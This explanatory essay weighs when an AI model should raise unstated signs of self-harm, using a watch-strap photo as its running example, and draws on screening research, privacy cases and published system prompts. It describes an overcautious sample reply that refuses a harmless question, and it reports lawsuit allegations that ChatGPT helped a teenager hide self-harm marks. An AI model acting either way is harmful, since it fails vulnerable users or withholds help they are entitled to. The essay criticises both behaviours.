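The evidence on treatment also made the panel cautious. Pooled trials of suicide prevention for people at increased risk did not show a clear reduction in attempts (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.73 to 1.22). In one trial of 18,882 adults, a low-intensity online programme that taught coping skills was associated with a 29% higher rate of suicide attempts than usual care. The interval extended down to a 2% increase, so the true effect may be small, and the trial tested only one programme. Still, an assistant that responds to a disclosure with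 self-help exercises shouldn't assume they are harmless.

Supporters of screening thought the existing evidence was good enough. When the youth statement was still a draft, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Urges Preventive Medicine Experts to Broaden Suicide Screening* (2022) asked the panel to recommend annual screening for all children and adolescents, with or without symptoms. It argued that screening identifies young people at risk and connects them to care. But the panel also wanted evidence that the people identified end up better off.

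The adult statement was still in effect when American Family Physician reprinted it in March as *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026). Revising either statement could take a while, because the panel can't vote on new recommendations without meeting. In *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads*, two former chairs discuss the abrupt cancellation of the panel's last three scheduled meetings.

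### What universal screening costs a hospital

Many hospitals already screen everyone. The medical centre in Cotter and colleagues' study used the ASQ 76,924 times in the year from May 2023, with patients aged 12 and older. The result was positive 2,735 times (3.6%), or seven to eight times a day. After each positive screening on a medical ward, the nurse must notify the attending doctor and request a psychiatric consultation. If the patient is currently having suicidal thoughts, as 1,086 were, staff must also assign someone to watch them constantly.

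Even so, the screening probably missed people. Only 2.4% of adults over 24 screened positive. AHRQ's *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (2024), a US government summary of ED-SAFE, says 3% to 8% of emergency patients have suicidal ideation when screened, and the ASQ rate should be higher than that because a past attempt also counts as a positive screen. The two groups of patients may have been different, but some patients may not have answered openly, or some nurses may have hurried through the questions.

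*Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department* reports that staff, using two screening tools, completed the screening at 84.8% of 30,328 visits. Among patients who came back within six months, those with a high-risk result were 15.5 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those with a minimal-risk result.

But *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, which appears to cover the same patients, reports that only 181 of the 495 treated for a later attempt (36.6%) had screened as moderate or high risk. Of the 1,587 patients who screened at those levels, about 11% were treated for a later attempt. The care that followed screening may have helped some of the other 89%, so their results were not necessarily false alarms.

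### When software does the asking

Much of the evidence on safety does not depend on having a sympathetic person ask the question. The New York trial asked it in a survey. People have also answered such questions far more often than any assistant would ask them. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* describes a study that asked people about their mood and thoughts of suicide and self-harm five times a day for a week. The participants included people with a recent suicide attempt, and the repeated questions did not make such thoughts more common. When the paper was written, nobody had run the equivalent test for self-injury itself.

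The IBD-BOOST trial shows how software and people can divide the work. Its 780 participants filled in a depression questionnaire that includes a question about thoughts of self-harm. According to *Development and preliminary evaluation of a suicidal risk assessment protocol*, the database alerted the researchers when someone's answers called for a risk assessment, and a trained researcher then phoned that person. Researchers phoned 41 people, and all but one agreed to the assessment. They rated 24 as low risk, 16 as medium and none as high, though 12 had previously attempted suicide. All except two wanted information about professional support.

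The participants said they appreciated the call, which is promising, but Harris and Goh found that people tend to give researchers answers that make a good impression. The participants had also agreed to join a study and answer health questions, whereas someone asking an AI assistant about watch straps has agreed to neither.

Some evidence suggests that asking people directly about suicide gives software more information than inferring it from their other answers. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, researchers trained models to estimate people's need for mental health support from their written answers. The simpler model seemed to miss suicidality in particular, and adding an explicit question about it improved the results significantly. Part of the improvement may come from the study's design, because the therapists whose ratings served as the standard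 judged each person's need for support immediately after assessing self-harm and suicidality.

It is less clear what software should do after someone says yes to a question about suicide. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a planned trial with anonymous visitors to a helpline's website whose self-test shows severe suicidal thoughts but who have no interest in contacting the helpline. Half will get an online intervention lasting ten minutes or less, and the other half will get general advice. An assistant will often meet people in that position, so the result should be useful. However, these visitors chose to take a test about suicidal thoughts, and none of the studies here tested a chatbot that brings up suicide by itself in a conversation about something else.

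### Asking everyone or asking one person

Some features of hospital screening probably make the question easier to accept. Everyone is asked, as on a crisis line, so nobody is singled out. At the hospital Ros and colleagues studied, staff introduce the questions with a script, and a positive answer is supposed to lead to a safety assessment, though records show that it doesn't always. No trial described here tested whether patients minded more without one of these features, so their importance is a reasonable guess.

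If an assistant asks about suicide because it noticed marks on a user's arm, it can at least say so. It is harder for the assistant to follow up when the user says yes, and the ED-SAFE results suggest that follow-up may matter most.

The hospitals asked everyone about suicide, but an assistant can realistically ask only some of its users. If 800 million weekly users answered yes as often as the patients in Cotter's study, about 28 million people would need a follow-up. Users are probably healthier than hospital patients, but even a tenth of that number would be far more than any company could assess.

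The Task Force's verdict of insufficient evidence also doesn't cover selective asking. It applies to people with no recognised signs of depression or suicide risk, and the Task Force lists the comparison of targeted and general screening as a question for future research. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them has arguably shown a sign, and the Task Force tells clinicians to know the signs, listen to concerns and make sure that people who need help get it. A few ambiguous marks in a photo are a harder case because the assistant doesn't know whether they are a sign.

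Of these findings, the one that asking about suicide is safe applies best to an AI assistant. It holds across schools, general practices and research surveys, and for people with and without a history of suicidal behaviour, so fear of planting the idea is a poor reason for an assistant to stay silent. However, the studies mostly measured distress and suicidal thoughts, and did not measure whether people who felt singled out would stop trusting whoever had asked.

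## Deciding whether to raise it

Clinical trials give little reason to fear that asking about suicide plants the idea, but that doesn't settle whether an assistant should ask someone who wanted advice about a watch strap. The assistant has to weigh the chance that the user is at risk, the harm of asking needlessly, and the harm of missing a real risk. Much of the disagreement is about the size of those harms.

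### The case for speaking

The argument for speaking is that many people at risk never say so, a question costs little, and missing someone can be fatal.

There is good evidence that people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves, even when they have a professional to tell. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal cites a study in which 39% of Australian adolescents and young adults with suicidal thoughts hadn't told their therapist. In another study, 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they hid it from a therapist or physician.

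Freedenthal also writes that two thirds of people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts in the week before their death. The figure in the original review was half; Freedenthal's gives more weight to larger studies. This weakens the case for speaking, because if at least half of the people that close to death said no, a tentative remark from a chatbot won't get the truth out of many of them. The figure probably overstates the problem, since it leaves out people who said yes, received help and survived. Even if the user denies everything, a check-in might help by showing them that they could bring it up later. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it in a chat about shopping.

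An unneeded check-in usually does little harm, but its effect varies a lot from person to person. Someone asked about cat scratches will probably laugh, but someone who spent years getting used to their scars may be hurt by the question.

Missing a crisis signal can be fatal, but that risk is a reason to speak up only to the extent that doing so would change the outcome. The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide shows why this limit matters.

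### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC give their account in the *First Amended Complaint*, and its claims about what ChatGPT and OpenAI's systems did are allegations.

According to the lawyers, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

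The lawyers also allege that Adam uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts in March and of fresh self-harm wounds in early April. They say the system recognised both kinds of injury, yet the conversations continued. Fortune (2025) reports that after a March attempt he asked how to hide the marks, and ChatGPT suggested clothing to cover them. Hours before he died, he allegedly sent a photograph of his preparations, which OpenAI's moderation software scored at 0% for self-harm risk.

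If that score is accurate, it shows how badly software can fail when it judges a picture without the conversation around it. After months of messages about suicide, the same picture should have left almost no doubt. But in most of the complaint, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT recognised the danger and responded terribly, including by giving harmful help. Adam had also stated his suicidal thoughts outright, so his case is only partly about unstated signals. The request to hide the marks is the closest example of one, because a teenager could send it without mentioning suicide.

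The lawyers also blame OpenAI's Model Spec. They argue that its rules required ChatGPT to assume good intentions and barred it from asking users to clarify their intent, so ChatGPT had to refuse suicide requests without being able to find out whether a request was about suicide. Under a narrower reading of the rule against asking, an assistant could still ask out of concern.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that in a November 2025 court filing, the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out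 that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. It acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. These general admissions don't establish what happened in the Raines' case.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) on coordinating the ChatGPT cases lists the Raine suit. By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. Swift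 reported in July, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), that the litigation could last for years. The Raines' allegations remain unproven.

Both sides' accounts complicate the case for speaking up. If OpenAI's count is right, someone who was plainly in danger died despite more than 100 suggestions to seek help. The suggestions may have been too formulaic, or the rest of the conversation may have undermined them, as the lawyers would argue.

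Lawsuits are also a skewed sample of missed crisis signals, because they come from chats where the distress was obvious to anyone who read them afterwards.

### The case for saying nothing

Most alarms about a rare danger are false. Even the good detector in the earlier example raised about seven false alarms for every correct one. The assistant shouldn't necessarily keep quiet for that reason. Reaching one person in trouble may justify seven awkward moments, though it would not justify seven unneeded calls to the police.

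Another objection is that the user chose the topic. Someone who asks about straps hasn't invited comments on their body, and an adult is entitled to limit a conversation to the question they asked. The best reply is that a check-in leaves the user in control, because the assistant still answers the question about straps and the user can ignore the rest. Mowshowitz similarly summarizes the position in OpenAI's revised Model Spec as warning people who seem to be making a mistake and then letting them make it. This reply justifies one remark, but not raising the marks again after the user has said they are fine.

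Being treated as a patient can also be humiliating. In qualitative research on self-injury scars, some people cover their scars to avoid stares, questions and assumptions about their state of mind, while others have come to accept them as part of their history. Suppose the watch-strap user stopped self-injuring ten years ago and has only recently started wearing short sleeves. A check-in would tell them that their scars are still the first thing noticed, even when they ask an AI assistant about a watch.

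Someone who favors speaking up could answer that shame also keeps people from getting help, and that a calm remark may ease that shame. This is fairly convincing for fresh wounds, as long as the remark isn't patronizing. It is much less convincing for old scars, since the person may no longer need help.

Unwanted safety messages from chatbots can hurt in a similar way. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who used AI chatbots for their mental health. Some found the safety responses upsetting because they felt rejected just when they had opened up. Participants also wanted better safety guardrails, so they seem to object more to scripted replies that end a conversation than to a chatbot showing concern. They had gone to a chatbot to talk about their feelings, so someone who is shopping may react differently.

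### Whether people would stop confiding

If raising a concern makes users more guarded, the assistant may lose the cues it relies on. Freedenthal predicts that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it started notifying the police, hotline staff or anyone else, and thinks confiding in a chatbot that responds well is better than being entirely alone with suicidal thoughts.

In the comments under the Speaking of Suicide post, one reader says that if ChatGPT notified people, he would switch to an uncensored model or run one offline on his own computer. He also says that when he applied for a gun permit, he was asked for a psychiatrist's note because he had once been in treatment. He concludes that a knowledgeable person has good reasons to tell nobody anything. Another reader warns every new clinician that they will get a stock denial if they ask about suicidal thoughts.

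A few comments on a website about suicide can't show how common such reactions are, but they do show that some people have thought hard about the consequences of an honest answer. These people mainly fear what happens outside the conversation. A check-in doesn't tell anyone else, but a user may not know that. They could see a question about their arm as the first step towards a police visit, especially if the company's policy is unclear.

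In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. A user who knew this would have less to fear from answering a check-in honestly, but few users will have read the policy.

### Samaritans Radar and the privacy objection

In October 2014, Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that anyone could sign up for. It scanned the tweets of every account a subscriber followed for phrases that might suggest distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber so they could offer support. Because each subscriber followed many accounts, a few thousand sign-ups were enough for the app to monitor more than a million accounts.

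The app scanned people's tweets without notifying them or asking their permission. Critics objected that it inferred sensitive facts about their mental health without consent. They also pointed out that a bully or an abusive former partner could subscribe and learn when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans replied that the tweets were public, but it suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the following March.

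The episode is strong evidence against alerting other people without consent, but weaker evidence against a check-in, because an assistant that asks about the marks reveals its concern only to the person who sent the photo. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids some of Radar's worst problems, since the user chooses the contact and learns that the contact may be notified.

However, part of the objection to Radar applies before anyone gets an alert. People had published their tweets but hadn't agreed to have software assess their mental health. Likewise, the watch-strap user shared a photo of a wrist to get advice about a strap. By inferring that they self-injure, the assistant produced new and very private information about them.

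One reply is that the assistant will notice the marks whether or not it mentions them, so silence only hides the inference from the user. If it asks, the user can correct a mistake. Commenting on everything visible in a photo would still be intolerable, and this reply doesn't justify keeping a note of the inference afterwards, because the user can't correct a note they don't know about.

### Telling a stranger about a mole

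Doctors face a related problem, sometimes called passer-by diagnosis, when they notice a sign of disease in someone who isn't their patient. In a well-known example from 2021, Nadia Popovici, who wasn't yet a doctor, was watching an ice hockey game in Seattle when she noticed a mole on the neck of Brian Hamilton, an equipment manager for the visiting team. She typed a message on her phone saying that the mole might be cancerous and held the phone up to the glass. The mole was a malignant melanoma, and doctors removed it.

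Few people would fault Popovici for telling Hamilton about the mole. It was on the back of his neck, where he couldn't easily see it. Early treatment of melanoma can save a life, and if she had been wrong, he would have made one unnecessary visit to a doctor. She also showed the message only to him.

Suppose that she had noticed that a stranger was very overweight and held up a message about heart disease. The risk would be real, but the stranger would already know their own weight and would almost certainly have heard the warning, so the message would only embarrass them. A third stranger might show early signs of an incurable disease. They may not know they have it, but they might prefer not to learn about it from a passer-by at a hockey game.

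Unlike Hamilton, the watch-strap user almost certainly knows how they got the marks, so the assistant can't tell them anything new about their arm. By checking in, it can only let them know that it noticed and is willing to talk about it. For a person with old scars, that is similar to the remark about weight. Checking in about fresh wounds is more like pointing out the mole, because the user may be able to do something useful today, such as treating the wound or getting support before the next one.

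The comparison also suggests that confidence alone shouldn't decide whether to raise a concern. Popovici was right to speak even though she couldn't diagnose melanoma through glass. It could also be wrong to mention a stranger's weight, even when certain about it.

### Deriving a threshold

These arguments conflict, and a small calculation helps to show where. Let p be the chance that the user is at risk, a the harm from a false alarm, and b how much worse it is to stay silent than to speak when the user is at risk.

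If the assistant speaks, it causes a needless cost only when the user is not at risk. If it stays silent, it causes a loss only when the user is. On average, then:

expected cost of speaking = (1 − p) × a

expected cost of silence = p × b

Speaking is better when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a. Rearranging gives the rule:

speak if p > a / (a + b)

For a check-in, suppose that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so a = 1 and b = 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. Most of the people an assistant checks in with under this rule won't need it, which is appropriate if the assumed ratio is right. At exactly the threshold, it checks in with 50 people who don't need it for each one who does.

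Alerting another person is different, because an unneeded alert might do as much harm as failing to send a needed one. If a = b, the threshold is 50%, and the assistant should send an alert only if the user is more likely than not to be in danger. For a check-in, p can be the chance that the user is struggling with self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but for an alert it should be the chance that they will come to serious harm soon, which is usually much smaller.

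The rule can also be stated in odds, which makes cues easier to combine. The assistant should speak if the odds of risk are greater than a to b. If the starting chance of risk is 1 in 1,000, a cue has to be about 20 times as common among people at risk as among others to raise that chance to the 2% threshold, and few ambiguous cues are that strong.

### How much the answer depends on the costs

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but nobody knows what it is. The threshold moves a long way as the assumptions change:

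| Cost of a false alarm (a) | Loss from a miss (b) | Speak if the chance of risk is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |

b can be modest even though a life is at stake, because most people at risk will survive even if the assistant says nothing, and some will die even if it speaks. Suppose that a death is a million times as bad as an awkward moment, that 1 in 200 at-risk users would die without a check-in, and that a check-in would prevent 1 in 100 of those deaths. Then b is 1,000,000 / (200 × 100) = 50.

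It is distasteful to decide how many awkward moments would outweigh a death, but any policy that lets some ambiguous photos pass without comment implies such a number.

The least certain of these numbers is how often a check-in prevents a death. If it is 1 in 1,000, b falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 16.7%. If it is 1 in 20, b is 250 and the threshold is 0.4%. So two people who agree about the photo and the value of a life can still disagree about whether to mention the marks, because one thinks a check-in is more likely to prevent a death. The calculation also leaves out smaller benefits, such as feeling less alone, which would raise b. If check-ins drive some at-risk users away, that would lower b, and if they did at-risk users more harm than good overall, the assistant should never mention the marks.

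Scale matters too. Suppose 100,000 users a week send photos that each suggest a 2% chance the user is at risk. Checking in with all of them reaches 2,000 people at risk and bothers 98,000 others. If those 98,000 tell their friends that the assistant nags, people may start to ignore its concern or crop their photos, which would make the next user at risk harder to reach. If counting this harm doubles a from 1 to 2, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.8%, so the harm from scale would have to be quite large to rule out check-ins altogether.

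A more intrusive response should be compared with the next mildest response rather than with silence. If a direct question would already achieve half of what an alert would, only the other half counts as the loss from not sending the alert. With a = 50, b then falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold rises to about 67%. But when someone may die within the hour and can't or won't seek help, an alert may be the only thing that works. If that raises b to 200, the threshold falls to 20%.

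### The watch-strap photo in three versions

In the first version, the forearm has flat, pale scars and the user has said nothing worrying. If such scars are five times as common among people at risk as among others, which may be generous, a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 0.5%. That is well below 2%, so the assistant should recommend a strap and not mention the scars. With b at 200, the chance of risk would be almost exactly at the threshold, but a remark about old scars would cause extra humiliation, which is a good reason to raise a as well, so not mentioning them seems right under most reasonable assumptions.

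In the second version, the wounds are fresh and unexplained, and the earlier estimate of 4.8% was rather generous. The assistant should check in if b is 50 but not if it is 10. It should also look again at the marks, because if they could easily be cat scratches, the case is no stronger than the one with old scars. Sensible people will disagree most about this version.

In the third case, the wounds are fresh and the user has been sending hopeless messages, which raises the estimate to 33% if the two cues are independent. That clearly justifies both a check-in and a direct question about suicide. Even if an unneeded direct question is five times as bad as an unneeded check-in, the threshold for asking directly is only 9.1%. If the cues overlap so much that the messages add only a factor of 2, the estimate is also about 9.1%, so the choice between a direct question and a check-in is close,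 but saying nothing would still be a mistake.

In the third version, the photo and messages alone don't justify an alert, because a 33% chance that someone is struggling doesn't mean a 33% chance that they will be seriously hurt tonight. If the user then says that they plan to act, the estimated risk of serious harm becomes much higher.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The table below turns these thresholds into a rough guide. The percentages depend on the assumptions above, so the order of the responses is more reliable than the exact boundaries. In the table, "immediate danger" means a sign that something may happen now or has just happened, such as a goodbye or a wound that needs urgent treatment. With a teenager, the assistant can reasonably move to a stronger response a little sooner.

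| Strength of evidence | No sign of immediate danger | Signs of immediate danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, below about 2% (old scars, or marks with a likely innocent cause) | Answer the question, with more care if needed | Address the visible danger, such as an untreated wound, whatever its cause |
| Moderate, about 2% to 9% (fresh, unexplained wounds) | Answer and add a check-in | Ask a direct question and say how to get urgent help |
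| Strong, about 9% to 50% (fresh wounds and hopeless messages) | Ask a direct question and offer crisis resources | Put safety before the original request, ask directly and urge the user to contact emergency services or a crisis line |
| Very strong, above 50% (the user confirms suicidal thoughts) | Keep talking, offer crisis resources and encourage the user to involve someone they trust | Urge emergency help at once, and alert another person if the service has a way to do so and the user can't or won't get help |

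## Wording the reply and following it up

When an assistant mentions a cue, the wording can make the same concern sound kind or accusing. Hardly anyone has tested wording for a crisis the user hasn't brought up. The closest guidance comes from clinicians and from Anthropic, which publishes the system prompts (standing instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation) for its Claude apps.

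### What to say first and how to name the cue

The assistant should usually answer the original question first, which shows the user that the answer doesn't depend on what they say about their arm. If the danger may be immediate, the assistant should address that first. For example, if a wound in the photo needs stitches, it should mention the wound before answering the question about the strap. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) says Claude must put the wellbeing of someone in crisis or distress ahead of the task, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm".

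The assistant should then describe what it saw and leave out what it suspects. For example, it can say "I noticed some marks on your forearm" but not "you've been hurting yourself," which states a guess as fact. In a September 2026 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to make claims about a user's mental state, and not to call what they are feeling "depression" unless they have used the word themselves.

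A pattern across many messages is harder to point out. If the assistant listed every bleak remark with its date, the user would feel watched. Anthropic asks Claude to raise its concern kindly, without recounting or auditing the conversation. One example is probably enough, but if the assistant gives no reason, the user has to guess why it is concerned and can't correct a mistake.

Anthropic also limits Claude to one question per reply. That is good advice here because a user who is asked about both their budget and their arm can answer only the budget question.

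### Three replies to the watch-strap photo

Suppose that the wounds look fresh, the user has said nothing else worrying, and they want to know whether the brown leather or the grey fabric strap suits them. One possible reply ignores the cue:

> The brown leather. It suits the slim case, and the grey looks a bit bulky next to it.

This would be the right reply to someone with old, pale scars. If the wounds are fresh but look like cat scratches, the reply is still defensible, but a user who half hoped somebody would notice will conclude that nobody did.

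Another reply overreacts:

> I can see self-harm injuries on your arm, and I'm extremely worried. You are in crisis and need help right now. Please call 988 or go to your nearest emergency room. I can't discuss watch straps while you are at risk.

Almost every sentence in the reply is a mistake. The assistant treats about a 5% chance of a crisis as a certainty and withholds a harmless answer. It also makes itself hard to correct, because a user who has a new kitten must now argue that they aren't in crisis.

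The third reply answers and checks in:

> The brown leather suits the slim case better. The grey looks a bit bulky next to it. I also noticed some marks on your forearm. They may be from something ordinary, and you don't have to explain them, but are you doing all right? If things have been hard lately, I'm happy to talk about that too.

The user can decline to answer by ignoring the second half. The main weakness is that "are you doing all right?" is easy to answer with a polite "fine". Asking whether they made the marks on purpose would get a clearer answer, but at an estimate of 5%, about 19 in 20 people asked would not be at risk. The last sentence is a compromise that makes room for a longer answer without requiring one.

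### When to ask directly and when to give a number

If the same photo follows an hour of hopeless messages, the check-in is too vague. The assistant can say it is worried because of what the user has written and ask, "Are you thinking about suicide?"

Anthropic has told Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis, and to state its concern directly and offer to provide resources. This instruction appears in the April prompt for an earlier model, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026). For Claude Opus 5, it is missing from the July prompt, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), but present in the November prompt. Anthropic gives no reason for the rule or for the changes. One plausible reason for the rule is that counsellors ask about plans and timing to decide whether to send help, and Claude can't send help.

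In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists found the opposite fault in seven chatbots' replies to a user in crisis. They objected that the chatbots did no appropriate risk assessment and weren't directive enough. Ursula Whiteside, a suicide prevention psychologist interviewed in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), also wants a chatbot to first find out whether someone may act today or has thoughts that come and go.

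Trials of asking about suicide support the therapists' view, at least for a single plain question. An assistant has much less reason to work through a clinical checklist. If the person says yes, it needs to know whether they might act soon, because that determines what it should say next. More detail about a plan would rarely change its response.

Crisis resources belong in the reply when the evidence is strong or the user has confirmed the concern. Under Anthropic's distinction, Claude offers to provide resources if it only suspects a crisis and gives them if the crisis is clear. An offer such as "Would it help if I found someone you could text?" is easy to turn down and doesn't imply that the assistant has concluded the user is in crisis.

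An assistant should give a helpline number as soon as the need is clear. The therapists complained that two of the seven chatbots gave a phone number only two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts, and without a link to tap. The assistant should also avoid promising how the helpline will handle a call. Anthropic tells Claude not to make categorical claims about confidentiality or the involvement of authorities, since helplines differ and some can send emergency services without the caller's consent.

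### After the user's next message

If the user says it was the cat, the assistant's reply should accept that explanation. "Thanks for telling me. The leather might rub while those heal, so maybe start with the fabric" is enough. The explanation may be untrue, but questioning it would punish the user for answering, and giving a helpline number at this point would imply that they lied. The assistant should also avoid saying "I'm glad it's nothing bad", because a user who has just hidden self-injury would learn that the assistant considers it bad.

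"It's old" probably means the marks were self-inflicted and the user considers the matter closed. The assistant can thank them and go back to the straps. It shouldn't ask how the marks happened or praise the user for stopping, since "old" could mean ten years or ten days. If the wounds looked fresh, the assistant may have misjudged the photo, and arguing about healing times wouldn't help.

If the user is annoyed ("I asked about a watch"), the assistant should give a short apology without defending itself, such as "Fair enough, I'll leave it there." The question can irritate people whether or not they are fine, so annoyance is weak evidence about risk.

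Some users will ignore the question and ask whether the strap comes in black. The assistant should answer that and not repeat itself, because the user has seen the offer and can come back to it.

If the user makes a partial admission, such as "things have been a bit much", they have begun to talk about the subject. The assistant can then slow down, respond to those words, and ask whether they have been hurting themselves. If they have, it should ask separately about suicide and whether any wound needs treatment.

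Clinical advice and Anthropic's rules differ on what to say about self-injury. Saltz and Leibowicz describe dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for self-injury and suicide attempts. Its therapists acknowledge what self-injury does for a person, such as easing an unbearable feeling, while teaching other ways to cope. In the September prompt, Anthropic forbids Claude to tell anyone that self-harm helps, even if they say so first. An assistant can follow both by acknowledging the feeling: "It sounds as if you badly needed that to stop for a while."

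They also differ on coping techniques. The therapy uses changes of temperature, and Whiteside recommends cold water, but Anthropic rules out anything that relies on discomfort or sensory shock because such techniques may reinforce the habit. The therapy also uses paced breathing, and Whiteside recommends it too. Anthropic's rule doesn't exclude it, so it is the safer suggestion for an assistant.

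If the user confirms that they are thinking about suicide, the assistant should thank them for saying so and ask whether they might act on it today. If they might, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line now and to get another person into the room. Whiteside suggests opening with "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", which suits someone who can't think much further ahead. If the danger isn't immediate, the assistant has time to talk. Saltz and Leibowicz say that skilled clinicians validate a patient's pain and also gently question distorted beliefs, for instance by asking someone who feels like a burden to look at the evidence together. The assistant should do the same rather than agree with everything the user says.

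In either case the assistant should keep replying. Some models withdraw from users at this point, which may confirm the fear that made those users hesitate to speak.

### When to let it rest and when to return

After one check-in, the assistant should not raise the matter again unless something new happens, such as fresh wounds that weren't in the first photo, a hopeless remark, or a request for something dangerous. A second photo of the same arm isn't enough on its own.

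The odds calculation shows why a new cue can matter even after a denial. Take the photo that gave an estimate of 4.8%, and suppose that "it was the cat" divides the odds by 5. The estimate falls to about 1%, too low to justify another question. If the user later writes something bleak that is ten times as common among people at risk, it rises to about 9%, roughly the threshold used earlier for a direct question. (The ratios are again invented.)

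When the assistant returns to the subject, it should talk about the user's new remark, for example by saying "You said there's no point planning for the summer, and that worried me." This gives the user something to respond to, whereas bringing up their earlier explanation ("Earlier you told me it was the cat") would accuse them of lying.

### When the original request becomes unsafe

Advice on watch straps is harmless whatever the marks mean, so the only reason to withhold it is to deal with something more urgent. For other requests, the assistant should ask whether the answer would help this person get hurt if the worst plausible reading of the cue were true.

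OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse only the unsafe part of a request and to answer the rest cautiously where it can. Anthropic has a stricter rule for Claude. If someone mentions distress or a difficult experience and asks for information they could use for self-harm, such as information about medications, Claude should withhold it and address the distress instead. Read literally, this rule would apply to a widower who asks whether a new prescription clashes with his usual painkiller, and a refusal could put him in danger. OpenAI's approach seems better for him. The assistant can say whether the two are safe together as prescribed, suggest that he confirm it with a pharmacist, and leave out the amounts that would cause harm.

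An assistant shouldn't give dangerous information just because the user denies being at risk, since a user at risk can say they are fine. Anthropic applies similar logic to disordered eating. Once a user shows signs of it, Claude gives no specific diet or exercise targets for the rest of the conversation.

Some requests are safe to answer but involve a step the user can't undo. If someone who sees no point in making plans asks how to find a new home for their dog, the assistant can answer honestly and include temporary fostering as an option. Fostering would suit someone moving abroad for a year, and it would let someone in crisis change their mind. A request for help buying rope after a job loss is harder because the ordinary item is also the danger. In that case, the assistant should hold back the shopping advice while it raises its concern.

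### Whether helpline messages lead to help

Search engines have shown helpline notices above suicide-related results since about 2010. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed ten months of searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

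Cheng and Yom-Tov also compared search engines in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google showed notices and Bing didn't. In Hong Kong, 75% of Google users and 70% of Bing users searched for suicide again. In Taiwan, 76% of Google users and 80% of Bing users did. The differences were in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm and that any improvement in later searches is small. But the main purpose of a notice is to get people to call the number, and they couldn't tell from search logs whether anyone did.

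*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports more hopeful results. Many people clicked on an advert even though a helpline banner was probably on the same page, and a high number then called the national hotline from the page the advert linked to. A second offer of help in a different form may reach people who ignored the first.

Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that many social media platforms automatically show hotlines when users search for or post crisis-related content, but that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines.

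The best test of wording is a Dutch trial of people who visited a helpline's website but were reluctant to make contact. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* reports the results for the 772 people who finished it. Everyone said what was holding them back, and one group then received a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. In that group, 33.1% used a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given standard advice. The tailored message slightly raised people's own estimates of how likely they were to make contact later, but stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do.

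In both groups of the trial, about a third of participants went on to the page about contacting the helpline, or more than a fifth if everyone who dropped out is counted as not having used the link. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test do so. The comparison is loose because the participants had volunteered for a study. But the trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and an easy choice at the right moment may matter more than persuasive text. This suggests that an assistant should offer one tappable link rather than a paragraph of encouragement.

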